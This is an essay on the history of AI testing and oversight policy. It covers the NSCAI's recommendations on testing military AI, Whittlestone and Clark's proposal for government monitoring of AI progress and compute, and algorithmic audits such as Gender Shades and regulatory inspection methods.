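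Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress wanted advice on how to advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. It listed subjects including competitiveness, investment, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use.

Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. VentureBeat reported that other members held posts at Oracle, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon, companies that could profit if the government bought more AI. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest. In those chapters, the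 commission asks for 8 billion dollars a year for defence AI research, and for civilian AI research funding to reach 32 billion by 2026. The commission unanimously approved the full report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

The commissioners wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), they warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that delay would leave Americans facing "a 21st century adversary with 20th century tools". But they also called some current systems "narrow and brittle", and thought hurrying could backfire. They argued that if AI often failed, commanders would not adopt it, operators would not use it and Congress would stop paying for it. They therefore treated testing as a condition for using AI in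 defence.

### Justified confidence

Chapter 7 of the final report deals with testing. Its summary, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, takes its main term from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". People need such grounds before they depend on a system, and they need stronger grounds the more they depend on it. An officer who uses software to identify targets needs far more evidence that it works than an analyst who uses translation software to skim foreign newspapers.

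The commission noted that people are prone to trusting AI systems more or less than the evidence warrants. A crew may trust a system because the vendor's demonstration went well, or ignore a good one because it once made an embarrassing mistake. The commission wanted to measure how well people and AI systems perform together.

The commission did not say how much evidence is enough. Officials would have to decide case by case "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence", weighing a system's risks against its benefits. This flexibility makes sense for an organisation that uses AI for both payroll and air defence, but it also lets a commander who badly wants a system settle for thin evidence, especially if a rival already has something similar.

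### Why traditional testing was not enough

Defence engineers call their routine for producing this evidence TEVV. *Testing* means running the system and recording what happens, and *evaluation* means judging the results. *Verification* checks that the system meets its specification. *Validation* checks that it does what its users need, where they need it. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specification left out something important.

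For a conventional weapon, the military sets most performance requirements during design. Developmental testers check the system against them, and operational testers later try it under realistic conditions. This works well when engineers understand how the system behaves between the conditions tested. If an aircraft handles safely at 300 and 500 knots, they have good physical reasons to expect the same at 400.

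The commission argued that AI systems often fail at the limits of their competence, and that those limits are hard to know in advance. Software and people have limits too, but the science of predicting when and why an AI system will fail is less developed.

Suppose the air force has an image classifier that detects trucks in drone video. Its developer trained it on desert video, and testers try it on 1,000 new desert images that each contain a truck. It detects 950 of the trucks, or 95 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Testing another 3,000 desert images would halve that margin, but it would not help testers predict how well the classifier will work over forest, where trees hide part of each truck and shadows look like vehicles.

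The table shows one possible result for a day on which the classifier examines 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a truck. All the numbers are invented.

| | Desert | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks found | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms | 99 of 9,900 | 792 of 9,900 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 49% | 7% |

In the forest, only about one alert in 14 is a real truck, so an analyst who checks every alert may soon stop checking. The classifier also misses four trucks in ten, so an analyst who still trusts the desert results may assume the road is empty when there are no alerts.

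The testers could try to cover every condition beforehand. Five kinds of terrain, four seasons, three levels of light and three altitudes make 180 combinations. At 1,000 labelled truck images for each, they would need 180,000. Even these would not cover every condition, because the enemy could paint its trucks a different colour.

The commission suggested labeling each system with the narrow task for which developers had designed and tested it, and requiring new tests when someone uses it in a different setting. In the example, a label reading "trucks, desert, daylight" would have warned the air force before the drones reached the forest. The commission also wanted systems to monitor their own components and handle errors when something unusual happens. Such a monitor could warn the analyst that the images no longer resemble the training data.

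The developer could then retrain the classifier on forest images, but the testers would have to retest it on desert images, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well.

### What the commission recommended

The commission concluded that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed", and that the government would have to pay for research on how to do it. It recommended that the Department of Defense:

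- establish a TEVV framework and culture that integrates continuous testing
- make TEVV tools and capabilities more readily available across the department
- update or create live, virtual and constructive test ranges for AI systems
- restructure the processes behind the requirements for designing, developing and testing systems

In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people use simulators, and in a constructive test, the computer simulates the people too. For the truck classifier, a simulated forest would be an inexpensive way to look for weaknesses, though testers would still need real images to check the simulation's accuracy.

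In the full report, the commission called for testing from the writing of requirements through development, deployment, training and maintenance, with monitoring while the system operates. NSCAI (2020) had already proposed some of this in a memo the previous July, including a testing framework, tools for building testbeds and the use of partner laboratories.

The commission asked NIST to "provide and regularly refresh a set of standards, performance metrics, and tools" for what it called qualified confidence in models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes. NIST was to work with experts and users from industry, universities and government. Regular updates matter because a metric can become useless once every system scores well on it.

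The commission gave Congress draft legislation and a table of initial cost estimates. The only item for chapter 7 in the *Funding Recommendation Table* is $21.5 million a year for officials responsible for AI ethics and safety in the security agencies, each with two support staff. The table has no separate item for defence TEVV. Some of the $8 billion for defence AI research could have paid for it, but the commission did not set aside a share, so testers would have had to compete for the money with developers of new systems. The table also includes $25 million a year for AI testbeds at NIST.

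### Air Force practice two years later

The Department of the Air Force asked the National Academies, a body that advises the US government on science, to study how the department tested AI. The resulting report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), shows how far this testing had progressed about two years after the commission finished.

The department had made little progress on testing AI. It had 75 years of experience in testing aircraft and weapons, with dedicated staff, ranges and funding, but it had no department-wide policy for testing AI and no corps of specialists to do it. Project teams mostly followed sound commercial practice, but each made up its own procedures, so results were hard to compare and the methods would not scale. The lack of formal guidance also made it difficult for the committee to assess what the department was doing.

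This was partly because the department had few AI systems to test. It had not yet bought modern AI through a major acquisition programme, and most of its projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to existing systems. Informal testing may be enough for a prototype, but the committee worried that the department, which expected to adopt AI much faster, would not have time to build a testing organisation once adoption sped up.

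The department had appointed a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but the National Academies found that no one below the Secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the department. The committee recommended appointing a senior testing "champion" with that authority. It also found some progress, including a new proving ground for autonomy and AI at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

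In chapter 8 of its report, the commission had said that AI models can evolve as data changes, and therefore need more continuous testing than older technology. The National Academies committee refined this argument, pointing out that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field. Their developers train and test them first, and the parameters then stay fixed until someone retrains them. But the data they receive changes because of weather, faulty sensors or an enemy's interference, and there is little theory to predict how a model will respond. The truck classifier, for example, fails in the forest even though its parameters are the same.

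The committee also studied Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used commercial computer vision to search drone video. Maven's staff first searched existing military requirements for problems the software might solve, which avoided the long process of writing new requirements. The committee concluded from Maven and other projects that developers need to retrain models as operating conditions change.

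There is good evidence that the commission influenced this study. The committee quoted the commission's call for a new type of testing and explicitly endorsed its recommendation for continuous testing. There is weaker evidence that the commission influenced a September 2022 workshop for the Army, recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). The title includes "justified confidence", a phrase the commission favoured, but the organisers could have taken it from the engineering standard.

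The commission's report influenced what people wrote, but it did not quickly change military practice. More than three years later, the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, was still urging it to move to continuous testing. In February 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) told testers in a guidebook to get involved early in development and keep evaluating as the model changes. A month later, the think tank CNAS (2025) called for a testing framework across the armed forces. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then proposed a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, which Breaking Defense found intriguing but vague.

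### Why defence testing did not cover frontier models

The commission designed its testing programme mainly for systems that the government would use itself. A military buyer knows what it wants a system to do, can require access for testers in the contract, and can refuse to field a system that fails. The government has none of these advantages when a company releases a language model to the public. Agencies told the commission that they had trouble seeing into even their own systems, and vendors complained that nobody had made clear what their products should record.

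Defence testers also look for a different kind of failure, in which a system does not perform as intended. Suppose someone asks a language model how to make a nerve agent and it gives clear, correct instructions. The model has done what the user intended, so a tester mapping the limits of its competence in chemistry would count the answer as a success. To recognise the danger, the tester has to ask what other people could do with the model, and a specification for a military system gives her little reason to do so.

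In their January 2021 draft, the commissioners warned that hackers already had AI tools and that anyone could download software for making fake videos. They mostly asked for money to defend against such tools, including 60 to 80 million dollars a year for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to authenticate media and to detect and disrupt disinformation. They did not budget for examining commercial models before release. This omission is not surprising, because their mandate came from a defence act and GPT-3 was less than a year old when they finished.

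Some of the Commission's proposals reached beyond the armed forces. NIST's metrics and tools would have been useful to any developer. The full report, as the National Academies quote it, called for standards for testing both intentional and unintentional failures, along with example data sets for benchmarking and red-teaming. A laboratory testing a language model would need all of these metrics, tools, standards and data sets.

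Chapter 8 of the report, summarised in NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, deals with people whom government AI might harm, such as travellers wrongly flagged by border software. The commission wanted agencies to test for privacy and fairness and to give people a way to challenge decisions. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), it also wanted Congress to require risk and impact assessments from agencies such as the FBI.

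Critics thought this was too weak. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final AI Report* (2021) that the commission had proposed a task force to study the issues instead of recommending legal limits on the government's use of AI.

In the same chapter, the commission came closest to proposing an independent testing institute. It asked Congress to establish one or more centres where third parties could test AI systems related to national security that might affect people in the United States. The centres would have come under NIST, with a budget of 1.2 million dollars a year, enough to employ six people at 200,000 dollars each with nothing left for computers.

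## Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI

Six months after the defence commission reported, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments monitor AI across the whole economy, including systems they did not buy and research that had not yet led to a product. Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark had co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

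Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could get much of this information from public sources. AI researchers tend to post their papers online and compete on shared benchmarks, so an analyst could count the papers on a subject and track the best scores. Governments that had done this for image recognition or fake video could have considered the consequences well before the technology spread. Officials had already used one such trend, Moore's law, in their planning, to estimate roughly how much computation a given sum would buy in a given year.

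### Measurement and monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark define *measurement* as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and *monitoring* as continuing to measure something over time. For example, a government would be measuring a speech recognition program if it tested the program and found that it got 6 percent of words wrong for speakers from London and 12 percent wrong for speakers from Glasgow. If the government repeated the test every three months, it would be monitoring the program, and it might find that the gap had grown from 6 points to 10 after an update, which a single test could not show.

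A government could also compare trends. If AI tools for breaking into computers were improving faster than tools for defending them, it could put more money into cyber defence.

Whittlestone and Clark accepted that a meeting of experts is sometimes the best way to learn about AI, especially when a field has just changed quickly. But officials who don't monitor the field may not notice that they need a meeting.

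### What governments would track

The proposal covers products already in use and new abilities emerging from research. Governments could run existing tests on the products companies sell, as NIST did in its study of face recognition, but continuously. Where no good test exists, they could pay for one, such as a set of recordings for testing how well speech programs handle regional accents.

To monitor research, an analyst could start by counting papers. Computer vision accounted for 31.7 percent of the AI papers posted to the main preprint server in 2020. Paper counts measure a topic's popularity rather than its progress, so the analyst would also follow scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One variant of ImageNet contains photographs that AI systems tend to get wrong, and another contains cartoons and sculptures of the same kinds of objects.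 If scores rise on the original photographs but not on the variants, the systems have improved on familiar images without becoming more reliable on others.

Some fields, including robotics, have no good measure. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, Amazon ended the contest because progress had been slower than it hoped. Robots are expensive to test because they break, and physical conditions differ between laboratories. Whittlestone and Clark still wanted governments to look for better tests, since robotics could affect jobs and the military balance.

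They suggested six uses for the results:

- checking whether products comply with regulation, and checking again after updates
- ranking products by fairness or energy efficiency, so that buyers can compare them
- giving impact assessments clear and consistent measures
- comparing the strengths of different countries in AI
- directing research money, for example to a subject with many papers but little improvement in scores
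- giving early warning of risks and opportunities

Governments could publish a ranking without a new law, but they would need legal authority to make a company withdraw a product. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to help define what the assessments under the EU's planned AI law should involve, so that companies could not "mark their own work". They did not expect governments to carry out most of the assessments.

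### Keeping the core inside government

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and to keep the combined data sets, search tools and indexes. They expected three benefits. The staff doing the measuring would work closely with the officials who needed the answers. Governments would gain employees who understood AI and could advise other departments. Governments could also reuse the tools for new questions without depending on an outside supplier.

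Outside researchers would still do some of the work. For example, a government might decide to follow progress in synthetic images and pay a university group to read the papers and compare the results.

The failure that Whittlestone and Clark warned about was a measurement body with poor connections to the rest of government, whose findings did not help anyone make a specific decision. To avoid this, they advised starting with small pilot projects, each for officials who had already asked for the information. They suggested eight:

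| What officials want to know or do | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Reduce harmful bias | Find out which groups AI data sets leave out, and pay to fill the gaps |
| Know how competitive the country is | Analyse its research papers and technical results |
| Follow progress in an important field, such as industrial robots | Run competitions |
| Speed up commercial progress | Fund better tests in commercially important fields |
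| Prepare for changes in jobs | Track the use of AI for particular tasks |
| Learn what harm AI is causing | Keep a national record of incidents |
| Know which industries use AI | Count the systems in use in each industry |
| Know whom to regulate | Track who controls talent, data and computing power |

The European Commission's AI Watch had already tried some of this work. None of Whittlestone and Clark's eight pilots involves testing a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 for dangerous abilities, although they did want governments to examine products for "dual use" capabilities, those with both civilian and military or harmful uses.

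A government could start by funding a team in an existing agency, or it could create a new department. Whittlestone and Clark left such details for later discussions with policymakers.

### Estimating compute from a published paper

Whittlestone and Clark proposed measuring, among other things, the compute used to train new AI systems. An analyst can often estimate this from a research paper. For GPT-3, the analyst could use the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If a paper leaves these out but describes the hardware, the analyst can use that instead.

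Suppose a company reports that it trained a language model on 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The chip's manufacturer gives a maximum speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the analyst assumes that they reached 40 percent of that speed on average:

1,000 × 2,592,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 operations

This is about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3. If the chips ran at anywhere from 30 to 50 percent of their maximum speed, the total would be between 2.3 × 10^23 and 3.9 × 10^23. This estimate is imprecise, but the analyst would still notice if the next model used ten times as much compute.

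She could also estimate the cost. The company used 1,000 chips for 720 hours each, which would cost about 1.4 million dollars at an invented price of 2 dollars per chip-hour. At the same price, a model with ten times the compute would cost about 14 million dollars, and one with a hundred times would cost 144 million. An official whose largest university grant is 5 million dollars could see that academics would soon be unable to repeat such work. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to respond to such increases by funding some researchers to work at the new scale.

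The analyst could also use the trend to identify the few companies that could afford to build the next model, and use scaling laws to roughly estimate how far the model's error would fall.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues explained in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) why published compute figures are hard to compare. Chips can do more operations a second when they use less precise numbers, so two projects that report the same total number of operations may have used different amounts of hardware. Projects may also mix several kinds of chip. Some start from a model that somebody else trained, and it is unclear how to count that earlier work. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI laboratory account for the compute of a single project in great detail, to find out whether a common standard was practical.

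The larger problem for early warning is that a paper appears only after the company has trained the model. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested monitoring where people were using large amounts of compute, which could alert a government sooner. But to see a training run in progress, officials would usually need information from the developer or the company that rents out the computers. Brundage and colleagues noted that a growing share of computing took place in very large data centres, so a reporting standard adopted by relatively few companies could cover much of AI development.

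### A trial of the method

Clark, Miller and Gelles tried out the research half of the proposal in *Measuring AI Development* (December 2021). They worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which had built a database covering most of the world's scientific literature. The database groups papers into clusters based on which ones cite each other.

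For each subject, the researchers picked 10 to 20 important papers and looked for the cluster that contained most of them. They then examined how fast the cluster had grown and where its authors worked. Finally, they read papers in the cluster to find a common benchmark and recorded how the best scores on it had changed.

Whittlestone and Clark chose *re-identification* (recognising the same person or vehicle on different cameras) and *speaker recognition* (identifying people by their voices), two subjects that governments might want to follow for reasons of security and civil liberties.

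| | Re-identification | Speaker recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth in papers, 2010–2020 | 40% | 33% |
| Leading countries | China, by a large margin | United States and China, about equal |
| Universities' share of the organisations involved | 76% | 65% |
| Companies' share | 6% | 11% |
| Change in the best benchmark result | Average precision rose from 34 to 69.4, 2018–2021 | Equal error rate fell from 7.8% to 0.52%, 2017–2021 |

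The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally common. A rate of 0.52 percent left little room for the benchmark to show further progress, and researchers were already working on harder ones. Researchers had introduced SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, because scores on an earlier set had risen so quickly, but by 2021 it also had little room left to show progress. A government that monitored benchmarks would therefore have to keep replacing them.

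An official could have learned from these results that both technologies were improving quickly, and that only one of the 20 most prolific authors on re-identification worked in the United States, compared with nine in China. The benchmark results also helped show that the growth in papers reflected real technical improvement.

The method failed on the third subject, image synthesis, because papers on it were scattered across many clusters and the researchers had decided to use only one cluster per subject. A search across several clusters might have worked. This was a significant failure for a warning system because image synthesis includes deepfakes, which Whittlestone and Clark had named as one of the problems that took governments by surprise.

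The database also contained only published research. Sixteen of the 20 most prolific authors in each subject worked in education, mostly at public universities. Clark and colleagues recognised that this was partly because academics publish their work, but could not tell how much it skewed the results. The results could be skewed much more for large language models, which companies were developing and sometimes keeping private.

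Clark and colleagues advised the US government to fund a shared database of papers and another of benchmark results, which NIST might host. They suggested updating the counts of papers twice a year and the benchmark results every quarter. They presented the benchmark database as a supplement to NIST's "intermittent" tests of face recognition, although NIST had by then made its test continuous. NIST could still have used the database to see how far published research was ahead of the products that companies submitted.

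Aiken, a colleague at the centre, warned against relying too heavily on such figures in *Catherine Aiken's Testimony Before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. She said benchmarks, patents and investment had "come to define AI progress, when they are just steps along the path". She wanted the government to also measure how well the country turned research into economic, social and security benefits. For instance, counting papers on speaker recognition does not show whether banks use the technology or whether it prevents fraud.

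### A customer's access, or an auditor's

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that they imagined governments analysing what was commercially available, with no more information from companies than "a standard customer could expect to get". They were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property.

With that access, an official could send a language model thousands of questions and repeat the test after each update, but could not read the training data, examine a model before its release or check how much compute the company used. Whittlestone and Clark allowed that companies might share some confidential information with governments about emerging security threats, but did not propose requiring them to.

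The limit probably made the proposal easier for governments to adopt, because they could begin without a new law or a dispute over trade secrets. It also meant officials would learn about the most advanced models only when customers did, or when a developer chose to publish something.

Clark had already written a report with Brundage and 57 others that went further. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* grew out of a workshop in April 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. It focused on the problem that people outside a company could not check its claims about the safety, security, fairness or privacy of its AI. They suggested that independent auditors could receive "privileged and secured access" to private information to assess whether such claims were true. An auditor who knew how much computing power a company had could also notice if the company's reported projects accounted for only part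 of that power.

Brundage and colleagues were less certain about who should do the auditing. They described several options, including private firms of experts and an independent body with government-backed power to impose penalties. AI auditing had no established methods and would need funding, so they recommended a task force to study the options rather than asking governments to start auditing immediately.

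They also recommended that developers run red-team exercises, pay outsiders who find biases or safety faults, and share information about incidents. These measures would reveal problems that a company had not anticipated, but when a red team works for the developer, the public still depends on what the developer chooses to disclose.

Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to give academics much more computing power so that outsiders could check more for themselves. Researchers can test a model remotely with little compute, but they may find further problems if they can reproduce it and examine it on their own machines. Some language models were already too large to run on a single computer. A government that paid for this compute would increase independent testing without employing the testers itself.

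Even a good audit has limits. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a narrow claim, such as a score on one safety test, is easier to verify than the broad claim that a system is safe. Companies may also ignore a bad audit result if the people the system harms have too little power to make them respond.

Whittlestone and Clark did not cite this report, but Clark co-wrote it, and Brundage and colleagues thanked Whittlestone for comments on earlier versions. The AI Index, another forerunner, says it held a conference on measuring AI in 2019 and published a report on the subject the following year. The idea of estimating compute by reading papers came from a 2018 analysis at OpenAI by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both of whom Whittlestone and Clark thanked.

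### Their predictions, five years later

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not adopt something like their proposal, companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring over "the coming years" to release harmful technology. The gap between what companies and governments knew would widen, and lawmakers surprised by new products would pass hurried, imprecise laws. Other organisations, most likely privately funded, would start measuring AI in ways that suited narrow commercial interests.

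These predictions are difficult to test because they have no deadline, and because the British and American institutes met part of the need from November 2023. The prediction of a widening information gap has the best evidence. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size, training compute and amount of training text. In March 2023 it cited competition and safety as reasons to withhold all of these for its next major model, GPT-4, along with details of the hardware and training method. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, accepted that a company may have good reasons for such secrecy, but noted that it made work harder for governments and regulators.

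The GPT-4 decision also exposed a weakness in the proposal. Analysts usually estimate a model's compute from its size and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and the training time, but GPT-4's technical report did not give the figures needed for either method. Two months earlier, in the handbook chapter *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) had again recommended that governments monitor AI through the technical literature. He warned that most governments were becoming less able to understand AI just as its use was growing.

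The Ada Lovelace Institute adopted Whittlestone and Clark's definitions of measurement and monitoring, but asked for more access. It wanted standard, mandatory disclosure of information such as compute, and suggested that the British government ask leading laboratories to tell it when they began large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) shows that in August 2026 researchers were still worried about how little governments knew about AI development. It calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with legal protection for whistleblowers. It warns that without this information, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

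The prediction about hurried laws has less support. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* found that the number of laws mentioning AI across 25 countries rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The increase doesn't show that the laws were careless, and most of it came before the period the prediction covers. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain were slow to act on some AI issues. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that US federal bills on self-driving cars and algorithmic accountability had stalled, and Britain held back from regulating frontier models even after it created its institute.

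It is even harder to show that companies took advantage of weak monitoring to release harmful products. Someone would have to identify a harm and show both that better measurement would probably have prevented it and that the company had benefited from the lack of measurement. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the British government lacked the tools to track AI developments effectively. This finding supports the claim that governments would be unprepared, but provides little evidence about companies' motives.

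Private companies do much of the measuring of AI. They test their own models and often, though not consistently, publish the scores. A committee of academics and people from industry leads Stanford's AI Index, one of the best-known public sources, and Clark was its co-chair while working at Anthropic. Public organisations also measure AI, including the OECD with its capability indicators and the British institute with its model tests. Whittlestone and Clark were therefore right that others would fill much of the gap left by governments, but industry's involvement does not show that the results served narrow commercial interests. The AI Index also counts laws and reports on ethics, which have no obvious benefit for a company selling models.

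### Clark's interest in the proposal

Clark had a personal stake in how governments would monitor AI. The paper lists Anthropic as his employer on its first page and thanks Amodei, the company's chief executive, among those who gave advice or commented on drafts. VentureBeat's article on the paper called Clark a former OpenAI policy director and did not mention Anthropic.

The limit on access would have suited a company like Anthropic, which could have kept its unreleased models and training methods private. There is no evidence that Whittlestone and Clark chose the limit for this reason, and Whittlestone, an academic, contributed equally to the paper. Other parts of the proposal would have made things harder for AI companies, because governments would have tested their products repeatedly, published unfavourable rankings and hired staff who could challenge their technical arguments.

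The best defence of the proposal against the charge of self-interest is that it would have made governments less dependent on what companies told them. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar case two years later, warning that officials who rely on outside providers may get a picture skewed by commercial priorities. Clark has continued to argue against leaving too much to industry, objecting with Hadfield in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that when governments rely heavily on companies for technical standards, private organisations make choices about values that should be made by democratically accountable organisations.

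A government with only a customer's access could have checked a company's claim that its product treats men and women equally well, but not a claim that the company had not trained anything more dangerous.

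## Regulatory inspection and algorithmic audits

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research ran one of the best-known tests of commercial AI with only the access any customer had. They sent photographs to three companies' online services and counted the mistakes. Their study became a model for research on how commercial AI systems treat different groups of people. Researchers in this tradition later wanted more than a customer's access, and asked for regulators who could compel companies to answer.

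### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs that classify faces as male or female. Most people in the existing test collections had light skin, and in one collection released by NIST the share was 79.6 percent. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of that collection, so a program could misclassify all of them and still score above 95 percent.

The researchers therefore made a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations covered a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into "darker" and "lighter". The table shows the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified.

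| | Microsoft | Face++ (China) | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The overall figures don't show these differences. Separate figures for men and women would also have missed much of the problem, because the programs did far better on lighter-skinned women than on darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the collection but at least 61 percent of each program's errors.

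To test whether poor photographs had produced the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained in these portraits, where Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women. The researchers could not identify the cause, partly because the companies did not disclose their training data.

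All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. It also tested products from two companies the first study had not named, and found error rates for the same group of 31.4 percent for Amazon and 22.5 percent for Kairos. The comparison suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to improve, but the companies may have differed in other ways, and those that knew about the portraits could have tuned their products to that kind of photograph.

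### Six methods for a regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguished between two kinds of algorithm audit. A *bias audit* is a narrow test for bias, like Gender Shades. A *regulatory inspection* broadly examines whether a system complies with the law or other norms. A regulator or professional auditor usually carries it out, using several methods.

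The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes six methods. The institute wrote it mainly for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which was about to become responsible for online safety. In evidence to Parliament, the institute said that civil society groups and academics had carried out the overwhelming majority of the audits it had found, and industry laboratories none.

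The 2021 report covers social media and leaves out bias audits, but a regulator could apply the same methods to hiring. Suppose an insurance company uses software to score applications for customer-service jobs and interviews the highest scorers. Several women who returned to work after having children complain that the software unfairly rejected them. The table shows what an employment regulator could learn about this case.

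| Method | What the regulator could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit: read the program, or a plain-English account of its steps | That gaps in employment lower the score | How many people lose an interview as a result |
| User survey: question applicants | Which groups report problems | Why the software rejected anyone |
| Scraping audit: collect data automatically from web pages | What the job advertisements say | The scores, which are not on a web page |
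| API audit: send test applications directly to the scoring program | How the score changes when one detail changes | What recruiters do with the score |
| Sock-puppet audit: apply through the website as invented people | Whether the process treats matched applicants alike | How real applicants fare |
| Crowd-sourced audit: have real applicants record and share their results | What happened to those people | Which of their many differences mattered |

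An API audit would probably be the best place to start. The regulator could send 2,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. If 600 applications in each group scored high enough for an interview, the software would appear to treat men and women equally.

The regulator then sends another 2,000 pairs, in which one applicant has worked continuously and the other has a two-year gap. This time 600 of the continuous workers qualify, or 30 percent, but only 360 of those with a gap, or 18 percent. If 30 percent of the women who apply have such a gap and 5 percent of the men do, then out of every 1,000 otherwise similar applicants of each sex, the software selects:

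- women: 300 × 0.18 + 700 × 0.30 = 264
- men: 50 × 0.18 + 950 × 0.30 = 294

The software therefore selects fewer women even though it ignores their sex. A test that changed only the names would not have found this. The regulator would also need the insurer's records to learn how many men and women have gaps, and would have to decide whether the insurer had a good reason for penalising the gaps.

By reading the code, the regulator could have learned that it needed to test for gaps. But the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that harmful behaviour rarely appears as an identifiable line of code, and that a code audit may reveal little more than interviews with the engineers would. Individual engineers in large companies rarely understand the whole system. Code audits are more practical for small programs. In one such audit, computer scientists found that a forensic DNA program had an undisclosed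 function that dropped data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match.

The regulator might next use sock puppets to check the whole hiring process, including the recruiters' decisions. The institute thought invented users were unlikely to noticeably change a large platform, because they would be a tiny share of its users. That reasoning doesn't apply to a small employer. If the insurer normally gets 3,000 applications, another 4,000 from invented people would outnumber the real ones and could push real applicants down the ranking. The regulator could instead send a few dozen invented applications through the website and test the rest through the API.

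Scraping works better on job sites that publish rankings. Researchers collected profiles from TaskRabbit and Fiverr, where people offer their services, and checked whether workers' race and gender were associated with their ratings and positions in search results. In one such study, the researchers did not have workers' locations. A site might reasonably rank nearby workers higher, but in a segregated city this would also produce racial differences, and the researchers could not separate this effect from racial bias.

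Crowd-sourced audits collect data from real people instead of invented users, but they can be expensive. The Markup, a news organisation, paid more than 2,000 Americans to install a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Its developers had to keep rewriting the software as Facebook changed its pages.

The institute wanted regulators inspecting a company to be able to read its policies, interview its staff and examine the results of its decisions, as well as carry out technical audits. In the hiring case, the most direct evidence would be the insurer's own list of who applied and who got an interview, which an outside researcher could not demand. The institute also wanted regulators to be able to make platforms provide APIs and to fine platforms that obstructed independent auditors.

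### Laws for inspecting AI in use

In the United States, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required companies to assess the effects of automated systems they used for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would have enforced the law with 75 additional staff. Congress did not pass the bill, and in spring 2023 the Commerce Department was still consulting the public on how to hold AI companies accountable.

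That bill would have had companies mostly assess themselves. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, also criticised the bill's definition of an automated decision system as so broad that an auditor would not know what to examine. They preferred that auditors ask questions based on existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violated particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it was biased.

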